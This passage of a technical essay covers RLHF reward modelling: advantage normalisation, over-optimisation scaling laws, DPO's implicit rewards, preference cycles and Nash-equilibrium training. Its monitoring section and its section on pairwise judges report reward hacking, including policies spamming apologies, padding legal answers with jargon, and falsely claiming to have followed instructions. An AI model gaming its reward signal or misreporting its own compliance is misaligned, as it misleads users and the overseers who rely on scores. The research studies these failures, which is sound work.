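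Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of each reward's scale, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but it can magnify noise. If the chat answers had scored 6.51, 6.50, 6.50 and 6.49, the best and worst would have received advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, although the reward model scored them almost the same. Without the division, the small gaps would stay small, but the developer would have to put the two kinds of reward on comparable scales by hand.

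Combining several rewards for the same answer is harder. Suppose one answer passes a check and gets 1 while another fails and gets 0, but a reward model scores them 2 and 5. The failed answer then has the higher total, 5 to 3, only because the reward model uses a wider scale. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them. Here, each answer gets +1 for one reward and −1 for the other, so they tie unless the developer weights one reward more heavily.

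Normalising each reward separately also preserves information that is lost when the sum is normalised. Suppose one of two answers passes two tests and the other passes neither, so the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO turns these into +1 and −1, the same values it would give if the answers differed on only one test. GDPO gives +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second, before a final rescaling across the batch.

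*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) encountered the same problem when training an image generator on two rewards, a Bradley-Terry preference score and a yes-or-no checklist of whether the image matched the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

Learned scores can also provide a signal where a test gives none. If all the answers to a mathematics problem are correct, their advantages are zero, although some may be clearer than others. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a reward model to rank answers that received the same verdict from a checker, and bounds the learned scores so that the checker still determines which answers count as correct. The bounds matter because the reward model failed to separate right from wrong on some problems. On the median problem, it ranked a correct answer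 above an incorrect one 92% of the time, but those failures lowered the mean to 79%.

This is a strong argument for giving each answer a single number, but a weaker one for scoring each answer alone, because developers can also add pairwise results to other rewards. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had a judge compare each answer with two others from the same group. The judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and an answer that scored 4 in one comparison and 3 in the other received a base reward of 3.5. NVIDIA then added a term that favoured shorter reasoning and shorter answers, which cut verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy. It used the same algorithm and batch size as it did for training on verifiable tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) likewise adds two normalised bonuses, each with a weight of 0.1, to a pairwise quality reward.

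### Monitoring and over-optimisation

During training, a developer can plot the average reward against the KL distance between the policy and its starting point. The plot shows how much reward the policy has gained as it has moved away from that starting point, which helps the developer choose when to stop. Its weakness is that the policy is being trained to raise the same reward that the plot measures.

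Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. With further optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

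With d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2 for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25. The KL distance of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Beyond that, drawing more samples makes the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

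Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance and acted much like early stopping, though this result may depend on the experimental settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

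How far a developer can safely go depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised setting in which answers have independent, normally distributed true scores. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting model risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.69 more KL, which for best-of-n means doubling the number of samples.

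They tested the effect of data quantity with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

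Both studies used a scalar model to generate the "human" preferences, so those preferences contained no cycles. The policies still over-optimised because the learned scores copied the true ones imperfectly, not because the methods assumed that true scores exist. The upper limit in Aouad and colleagues' theory also holds for any way of learning from the comparisons, so a general preference model couldn't beat it in that setting. Training on a learned score does lead to over-optimisation, but that isn't by itself a reason to prefer pairwise methods.

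Outside such experiments, developers cannot plot a gold curve. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that began giving high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, its rewards rose, and the training run collapsed.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the average proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL distance was still below 0.01, so a small KL distance did not guarantee safety. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points.

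The book *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a rising score "a hypothesis about quality, not quality itself" and recommends checking regularly whether the score still agrees with an independent measure on a fixed set of cases. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that true quality doesn't always follow the familiar pattern of rising and then falling; it can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

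### Giving a pairwise judge a fixed reference

A pairwise judge can do most of the same jobs if it scores each answer by its probability of beating a fixed reference answer, much like the reward method Wang and colleagues describe. *GRAM* (2025) instead scores one answer by treating the other as the reference, and one baseline in *RankBuffer* (2026) compares each answer with seven fixed answers.

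| Job | Does a reward model's per-prompt constant matter? | Could a pairwise judge with a fixed reference do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | Yes, by picking the highest win probability |
| Rejection sampling | No | Yes |
| Filtering data across prompts | Yes | Yes, if the references are similar in quality |
| Comparing checkpoints | Not on the same prompts | Yes, until both nearly always beat the reference |
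| Monitoring a run | Not on the same prompts | Yes, with the same limit |
| Reward for GRPO | No | Yes |

The reference answer can be an advantage for filtering, because a win probability of 0.5 means the answer is as good as the reference. A Bradley-Terry score of 0 has no such meaning, but subtracting the reference's score from the answer's gives a reward model the same advantage, since Bradley-Terry converts that difference into a win probability.

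The method requires a reference answer for every prompt, and the judge must read two answers to score one. The reward also becomes less sensitive to differences in quality as the policy improves. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer 4 points better than the reference wins 98.2% of the time and one 5 points better wins 99.3%, so a large difference in quality becomes a small difference in reward. Developers would need to switch to better references during a long run, and rewards plotted before and after each switch would not be comparable.

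A deeper problem is that a fixed reference puts every answer back on one scale. In the earlier 0.7 cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With C as the reference, B scores 0.7 and A scores 0.3, so B ranks above A even though most people prefer A. With A as the reference, C ranks above B even though most people prefer B. Using several references makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but each answer still gets a single score, and single scores can't represent a cycle.

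Policies can also exploit pairwise judges. Liu and Wang trained a policy with GRPO against Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. The policy's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of the gain disappeared after an adjustment for style. Its accuracy on the strictest IFEval measure fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

The policy had learned to say in its answers that it had followed the instructions. It did so explicitly in 56 of its 541 IFEval answers, compared with 1 for the original model. A policy trained against another pairwise judge, Rubric-RM, did not do this and improved on IFEval, so pairwise comparison alone doesn't explain the problem. A judge that counts words with a program is harder to fool with a claim about the word count, whether it reads one answer at a time or several.

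### Why DPO did not replace reward models

DPO seemed to remove the need for a separate reward model, and in principle it even provides a scorer for free. Rearranging the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The last term is another per-prompt constant, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers. What remains is an implicit reward, which any model trained with DPO can compute from its own probabilities. An ordinary scalar reward model is explicit by contrast.

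If implicit rewards worked as well as explicit ones, developers could use the DPO model for best-of-n, filtering and the other jobs of a reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two by training both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference data with the same loss. The table shows how often each kind of reward model picked the better answer after training on general chat data.

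| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counts against a popular explanation for the gap, which is that the implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit model, but couldn't produce a single valid route.

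Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than explicit ones do. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole text, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, so raising the probability of one phrasing can lower the probability of another that means the same thing. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then reworded the answers. The explicit models still chose correctly every time, while the implicit models chose correctly about 2% of the time.

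That weakness matters because a reusable scorer has to judge answers in wordings it has never seen. Explicit models also spaced the scores of different answers more widely, which other work by Razin and colleagues links to faster progress in reinforcement learning. But explicit models did clearly worse on mathematics and code, so they don't always generalise better.

DPO avoids the need to train and maintain a separate reward model, but it still suffers from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods follow the same formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning.

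DPO remains competitive for training a policy. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, it raised the starting model's average across nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.3. Their best PPO run scored higher, but most runs with a decent reward model from the right lineage only matched DPO. For a developer who only wants one tuned model from a fixed set of preferences, the extra work of training a reward model and running PPO is hard to justify. It is easier to justify when the same reward model is also used to select answers, filter data and label new pairs, including the pairs that DPO trains on.

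## The case against a single score

Scores are only useful if they rank answers correctly, and no ranking is correct when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. How much this matters depends largely on what causes the cycles, because some reflect what people want and others are errors.

### Where cycles come from

One person can have circular preferences between things that differ in more than one way. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series that ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4, with each step offering a slightly smaller prize at slightly better odds. Some people usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, because the odds looked almost the same, but took the better odds when choosing between the two ends. Tversky had picked participants who showed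 this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment is evidence that such cycles exist but not that they are common.

Preferences between a language model's answers could also form a cycle. Suppose a reader prefers the shorter of two answers unless the longer one has at least two fewer errors. Answer A has three errors in 100 words, B has two in 200 words, and C has one in 300 words. The reader prefers A to B and B to C for brevity, but C to A for accuracy.

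Cycles can also arise among people who are each perfectly consistent. Take three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, a standard example in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Cycles can occur without an exact three-way split. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) estimates by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle.

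A faulty judge can produce cycles even when one answer is plainly best. A language model that always picks the first answer it reads will produce a cycle if a developer shows it A before B, B before C and C before A, whatever the answers contain. Random errors can also produce cycles. With three answers, a judge that chooses at random between each pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

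A developer would want to respond differently in each case. If one person's preferences really are circular, there is no underlying ranking to recover. If each person is consistent but the majority's preferences form a cycle, the cycle disappears once the reward model's input identifies whose preferences it is predicting. If the cycle comes from a judge's bias, a general preference model that reproduces it has learned a mistake.

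### How often small panels produce cycles

Liu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical claim about majority cycles. They require only that a scalar reward give the higher score to whichever of two answers a majority prefers. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so Bradley-Terry is only one way to do this. Assuming no ties, they prove that suitable scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

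They then calculate how likely a cycle is when labelers draw their rankings from a Luce model. Each answer has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, and repeats this with the remaining answers. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a labeler puts A first with probability 4/7 and then B second with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 38%.

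The theorem covers a fixed number of labelers, at least three, who draw their rankings independently. It also requires all the weights to stay between two fixed positive bounds, so that no answer becomes overwhelmingly better than the rest. With n answers, the probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and the bounds. As n grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

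The case of three labelers with equal weights helps show why. They can rank any three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12, or 1 in 18, are cyclic. Thirty answers contain ten triples that don't overlap, so the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 answers, this lower bound rises to about 99.7%. A language model can write far more than 300 different answers to most prompts.

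Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences. The theorem doesn't quite support that, because pairwise preferences in a Luce model follow a Bradley-Terry model. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1 in a large population, people prefer A to B with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3, and A to C with probability 4/5. Scores of log 4, log 2 and log 1 reproduce all three probabilities exactly. Yet a panel of three people from this population still has a 2.5% chance of producing a majority cycle.

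The cycles in the theorem therefore come from having few labelers. As a panel grows, its majorities converge to the population's, which favor the option with the higher weight in each pair and contain no cycle unless some weights are equal. A reward model that learns from many labelers can recover those weights even if a panel of three would often contradict them. A stable majority cycle needs a population like the one in the Condorcet example, with three large groups whose rankings are rotations of one another, and no Luce model produces such a population.

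In one respect, though, the theorem is conservative. It assumes that every labeler is consistent, so it leaves out any cycles in individual preferences.

### What a single score does with disagreement

A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, even when people disagree about which answer is better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these scores rank answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average probability of being preferred to the other answers. This is because, as described earlier, each answer's expected number of wins under the fitted model equals its observed number. Raising an answer's score raises its expected wins, so answers that win more often must have higher scores.

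The result assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training data and networks only approximate these conditions, so real scores follow the Borda ranking only roughly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues focus mainly on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The omission is slightly better for most users but much worse for the few who need the grant.

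Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so Bradley-Terry scores that answer 1.39 higher. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time and β is 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum mentions it about once in a million answers. The comparisons would be the same if the students who need the information gained 1,000 units from it instead of 10.

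This is a serious problem, but a general preference model would share it. It would learn the same 80% probability, and with no KL penalty the Nash policy would never mention the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, though a Bradley-Terry fit does so when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The developer collects choices without asking how much they matter or who is making them, so the strength of the minority's preference is already missing from the data before any model assigns a score.

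Borda count and majority rule can pick different winners when there are more than two answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with five labelers. Two rank the answers A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by 3 votes to 2, and A beats B by 5 to 0, so there is no cycle and majority rule picks C. But A wins 70% of its comparisons on average and C only 60%, so Borda count and Bradley-Terry both rank A first.

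Liu and colleagues count this against RLHF, though it is not obvious that they should. Two of the five labelers rank C last and none rank A last, so a developer who cares about minorities might well choose A. In this case, the scalar model's choice is better for the minority than the choice made by majority rule.

B's role in that result is harder to defend. No labeler ranks B first, yet without it C would beat A by 3 to 2 and have the higher score. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the training data. This dependence also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count. If two of the three people who favour C falsely rank B above A, A's average falls to 50% and C has the highest score.

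Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured what pooling does in practice, on a dataset where some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested each reward model on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt.

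| Training data and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and ranked answers by a value near the bottom of the range. An answer that is helpful by one standard and dangerous by the other has a wide range, so it ranks low. This nearly halved the preference for harmful answers but slightly reduced helpfulness. The final output is still one number per answer, so at least some of the damage from pooling can be repaired without giving up scalar rewards.

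### How common cycles are

Most published measurements of preference cycles concern language models acting as judges. Ordinary preference data can rarely reveal cycles in people's preferences, because finding a cycle among three answers requires comparing all three pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison. InstructGPT's labelers considered more answers per prompt, but they ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

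A raw cycle rate can also overstate how badly Bradley-Terry fits. The model perfectly describes the population above that prefers A to B and B to C with probability 2/3, and A to C with probability 4/5. But if a different person judges each pair, the three verdicts form a cycle 18% of the time. A cycle counts against the model only if it persists when the comparisons are repeated.

Comparisons are easy to repeat when the judge is a language model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the results. The table shows how often the judge's preferences among three models' answers were intransitive.

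| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps throughout | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best model clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles roughly twice as often when the models being compared were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles barely changed with the quality gap and stayed near the 25% expected from coin tosses. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences on more than 96% of instructions, so its cycles are weak evidence about the answers themselves.

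The order of the answers affected GPT-4-Turbo too. It was more often intransitive on instructions where swapping the answers changed its preferences more, and averaging over both orders reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with picking one at random. But some cycles remained even where the order never changed which answer it favoured. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, much as Tversky's gamblers did.

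They also tried changing the prompt. Adding a checklist of criteria made cycles slightly rarer. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the responses but made its preferences more intransitive, which is a drawback for developers who use judges that reason before deciding.

Cycle rates for other judges vary widely. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) discards every verdict that changes with the order of the summaries. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples are cyclic, and four of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout produce no cycles. The rate is low partly because the filter probably removes many of the close pairs where cycles are most common. Still, the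 result suggests that order bias accounts for much of the apparent intransitivity in these judges.

Some newer judges still show the bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little preference for either position and gave inconsistent verdicts on 142 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908, and in 87% of those it chose whichever summary came second.

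A low overall rate of cycles can hide a high rate on particular prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and found at least one cycle for between 33% and 50% of the documents. Even a low rate of cyclic triples could produce figures this high, because eight summaries form 56 triples. If just 1% of triples were cyclic, independently of one another, 43% of documents would have a cycle. But on the worst document for one judge, Mistral Small 3.1, 30% of the triples were cyclic, more than the 25% expected if each comparison were decided by a coin toss.

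Even so, the cycles did little harm to the overall rankings. A method that looked for the ranking with the fewest contradictions beat a simple ranking by win rate for only one of the four judges. Xu and colleagues likewise found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. Rankings by win rate against a single baseline model did depend on the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all baselines. To address this, Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With an adjustment for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%.

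Averages over hundreds of instructions are more reassuring for a leaderboard than for training, because the policy learns from scores on individual prompts.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Real preferences are unlikely to be purely ranked or purely circular, so it helps to measure how much of each they contain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, apply a result from game theory that splits any set of preferences into two parts:

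log(P/(1 − P)) = f(y) − f(y′) + c(y, y′),

where P is the probability that people prefer y to y′. The function f gives each answer a score, equal to its average log-odds against all the answers. The remainder c is the cyclic part, and for each answer it averages out to zero.

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.73, B to C with probability 0.73, and A to C with probability 0.62. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 0.5, which gives A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The differences between these scores imply log-odds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The remaining 0.5 in each comparison forms a cycle, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A.

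These preferences have a sizeable cyclic part but don't form a cycle, because A still beats both other answers. The cyclic part favours C over A by only 0.5, which is less than A's lead of 1 in score. Three answers form a cycle only if the cyclic part is larger than every score gap that it works against. Small gaps are easier to overcome, which fits the finding that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were most intransitive when it compared models of similar quality.

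The example does break a weaker rule, strong stochastic transitivity. Under that rule, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates, which here is 73%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests language models' own choices, including gpt-oss-20b's choices in moral dilemmas, and finds more violations than independent noise around any single ranking could explain. Preferences, at least those of language models, can therefore be too complicated for one score without forming a cycle.

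Huang and colleagues based a reward model on this split. It gives each answer an ordinary score and a short vector, and the vectors supply the cyclic part. In two dimensions, the cyclic part depends on the angle between two vectors, so three answers whose vectors are evenly spaced around a circle each beat the next by the same amount. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues uses only the vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector length, such a model can't represent some cycles together with another answer that beats every member. Adding the score solves this because an answer with a high enough score can beat every member of any cycle.

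On RewardBench 2, the hybrid scored 57.6% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the better of two vector-only models. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the hybrid scored 71.0% and both alternatives scored 70.1%.

These gains of 0.9 to 1.7 points over Bradley-Terry are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic. Most of the benchmark involves picking the best of four answers, which a single score can do. With the larger base model, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.4% on factual questions, where there is little reason to expect cyclic preferences, and fell from 64.5% to 60.1% on mathematics. The extra outputs may have helped just by making the model more flexible. The vectors also have to average zero to separate the cyclic part from the ranking, but in the smaller model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so they probably carried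 some of the ranking too.

### Why the right order may be enough

Defenders of scalar rewards can concede that Bradley-Terry gets the probabilities wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only needs order consistency, which means giving the higher score to whichever answer is truly better. It doesn't need to predict how often people prefer one answer to another. If the true scores of three answers are 2, 1 and 0, then scores of 200, 5 and −3 work just as well for picking the best one.

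The argument doesn't depend on the exact Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes only that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the true gap between two answers is larger. A model that predicts their choices well will then mostly learn the true order too. Instead of Bradley-Terry, a developer can train an ordinary classifier on answers labeled as winners or losers, ignoring which answer each was up against, and use its log-odds of "winner" as the reward. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a random opponent, which is Borda count again. Across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, such classifiers were a workable alternative to Bradley-Terry.

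The formal guarantee is much weaker than the idea behind it. In one illustrative case, the theorem guarantees that the reward model orders at least 70% of pairs correctly if the model agrees with annotators on 99.75% of comparisons and the annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on 95% of pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reward models agreed with the preference labels only about 75% of the time, even on data similar to their training data.

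Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n depends only on their order. If the starting model gives three answers equal probability and β is 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 keep the same order but lead to 94%, 5% and 2%. GRPO's advantages depend on the gaps too. A developer can partly compensate by adjusting β, and as the penalty shrinks, both sets of scores favour the same top answer.

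More fundamentally, the argument depends on every answer having a true score. It is a good reply to the objection that human choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but it doesn't answer the objection that preferences are circular, because then there is no true order for the model to learn.

A defender of scalar rewards has to argue that preference cycles are rare or do little harm. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 51% to 49%. Whichever answer the model gives, at most 51% of people would prefer any particular alternative, so a developer could reasonably ignore the cycle. Measurements of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences lend this argument some support, since its cycles were most common when it compared models of similar quality.

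However, equal scores don't always mean that people are indifferent. In the 0.7 cycle from earlier, all three answers have the same Bradley-Terry score even though every comparison is lopsided. The same is true of the Condorcet example, where each answer has another that two-thirds of people prefer to it. To tell indifference from strong but offsetting preferences, a developer has to look at the individual comparisons, because the scores average over them.

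### Cycles that would change what a model does

A cycle affects the trained model most when it involves the best answers. Liu and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A 54% of the time, but a fourth answer, D, beats all three. D also has the highest average win rate, so both Bradley-Terry and majority rule put it first. Training that moves the policy towards the best answer ends at D, and the cycle among A, B and C does not affect the result.

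If no answer beats all the others, the choice of method matters. A policy that maximises a learned score can settle on one answer because it scores slightly higher, as in Munos and colleagues' example. In the Condorcet example, a policy that always gives A leaves voter 2 with their last choice, whereas a Nash policy would give each voter their last choice a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that under their Luce model, when there are many answers, usually none of them beats all the others. With three labelers, the chance that one does falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so four times as many answers means about half the chance. But this result has the same limitation as their theorem about cycles, because the uncertainty comes from asking only three people. In a large population with the same weights, the answer with the highest weight beats every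 other.

The cycle must also involve answers the policy is reasonably likely to write, because reinforcement learning gets no signal from answers it never samples. The preference margins must be wide enough to matter and must hold when the answers are shown in a different order. To look for such cycles, a developer could sample the current policy's best answers to a prompt and have many people compare every pair, in both orders and more than once. Recording who made each choice would show whether the cycle exists within individuals or only in the group. If it exists only in the group, a reward model that accounts for the user's circumstances could remove it and still give each answer a single score.

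## The general-preference proposal and how it trains a model

General-preference methods handle cycles among the best answers by training the model towards a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time, instead of towards a high score. Several algorithms approximate this policy in different ways.

### The game and its solution

Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a person prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′, averaged over prompts. A Nash policy is a solution to

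max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The inner part finds the rival that does best against π, and the outer part finds the π that does best against its strongest rival. A rival can always copy π and draw, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2. By the minimax theorem, some policy does guarantee 1/2.

If preferences do fit one scale, changing the goal doesn't change the solution. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is still the policy that maximises the reward. More generally, if one answer beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that answer. This protects against losing comparisons but can still leave a minority unhappy. In the earlier example with five labelers, the policy would always give C, which two of the five rank last.

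In practice developers also want to stay close to a reference model, so Munos and colleagues charge both players for moving away from it:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Its policy π* satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β),

where P(y ≻ π* | x) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from π*. The formula has the same form as the solution to the RLHF objective, with a win rate where the score used to be. But π* now appears on both sides, because an answer's win rate depends on what the policy itself tends to write. A developer therefore can't compute the rewards first and optimise afterwards.

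In the 0.7 cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A about 45% of the time, B 18% and C 37%. Only C's share rises, because C beats A, the reference model's most common answer.

The penalty weakens the guarantee so that it covers only policies at least as close to the reference model as π* is. None of these can beat π* more than half the time, but a policy further from the reference model can. In the example, always answering C wins about 55% of comparisons with π*.

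### How much welfare each method can lose

A policy can win half of all comparisons and still serve people poorly, as the Pell Grant example showed. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a quantity called distortion. They divide the best average utility that any policy could achieve within a given KL distance of the reference model by the average utility of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, reference models and KL limits. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

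The analysis assumes that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y′))). Each person therefore follows their own Bradley-Terry model, and people may disagree in any way. The number κ measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. At κ = 5, someone with utility 1 for one answer and 0 for another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons that include every pair of answers, and assumes that each method solves its optimisation problem exactly.

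Some distortion is unavoidable under these assumptions. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many possible answers. D is about 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5.0 at κ = 10.

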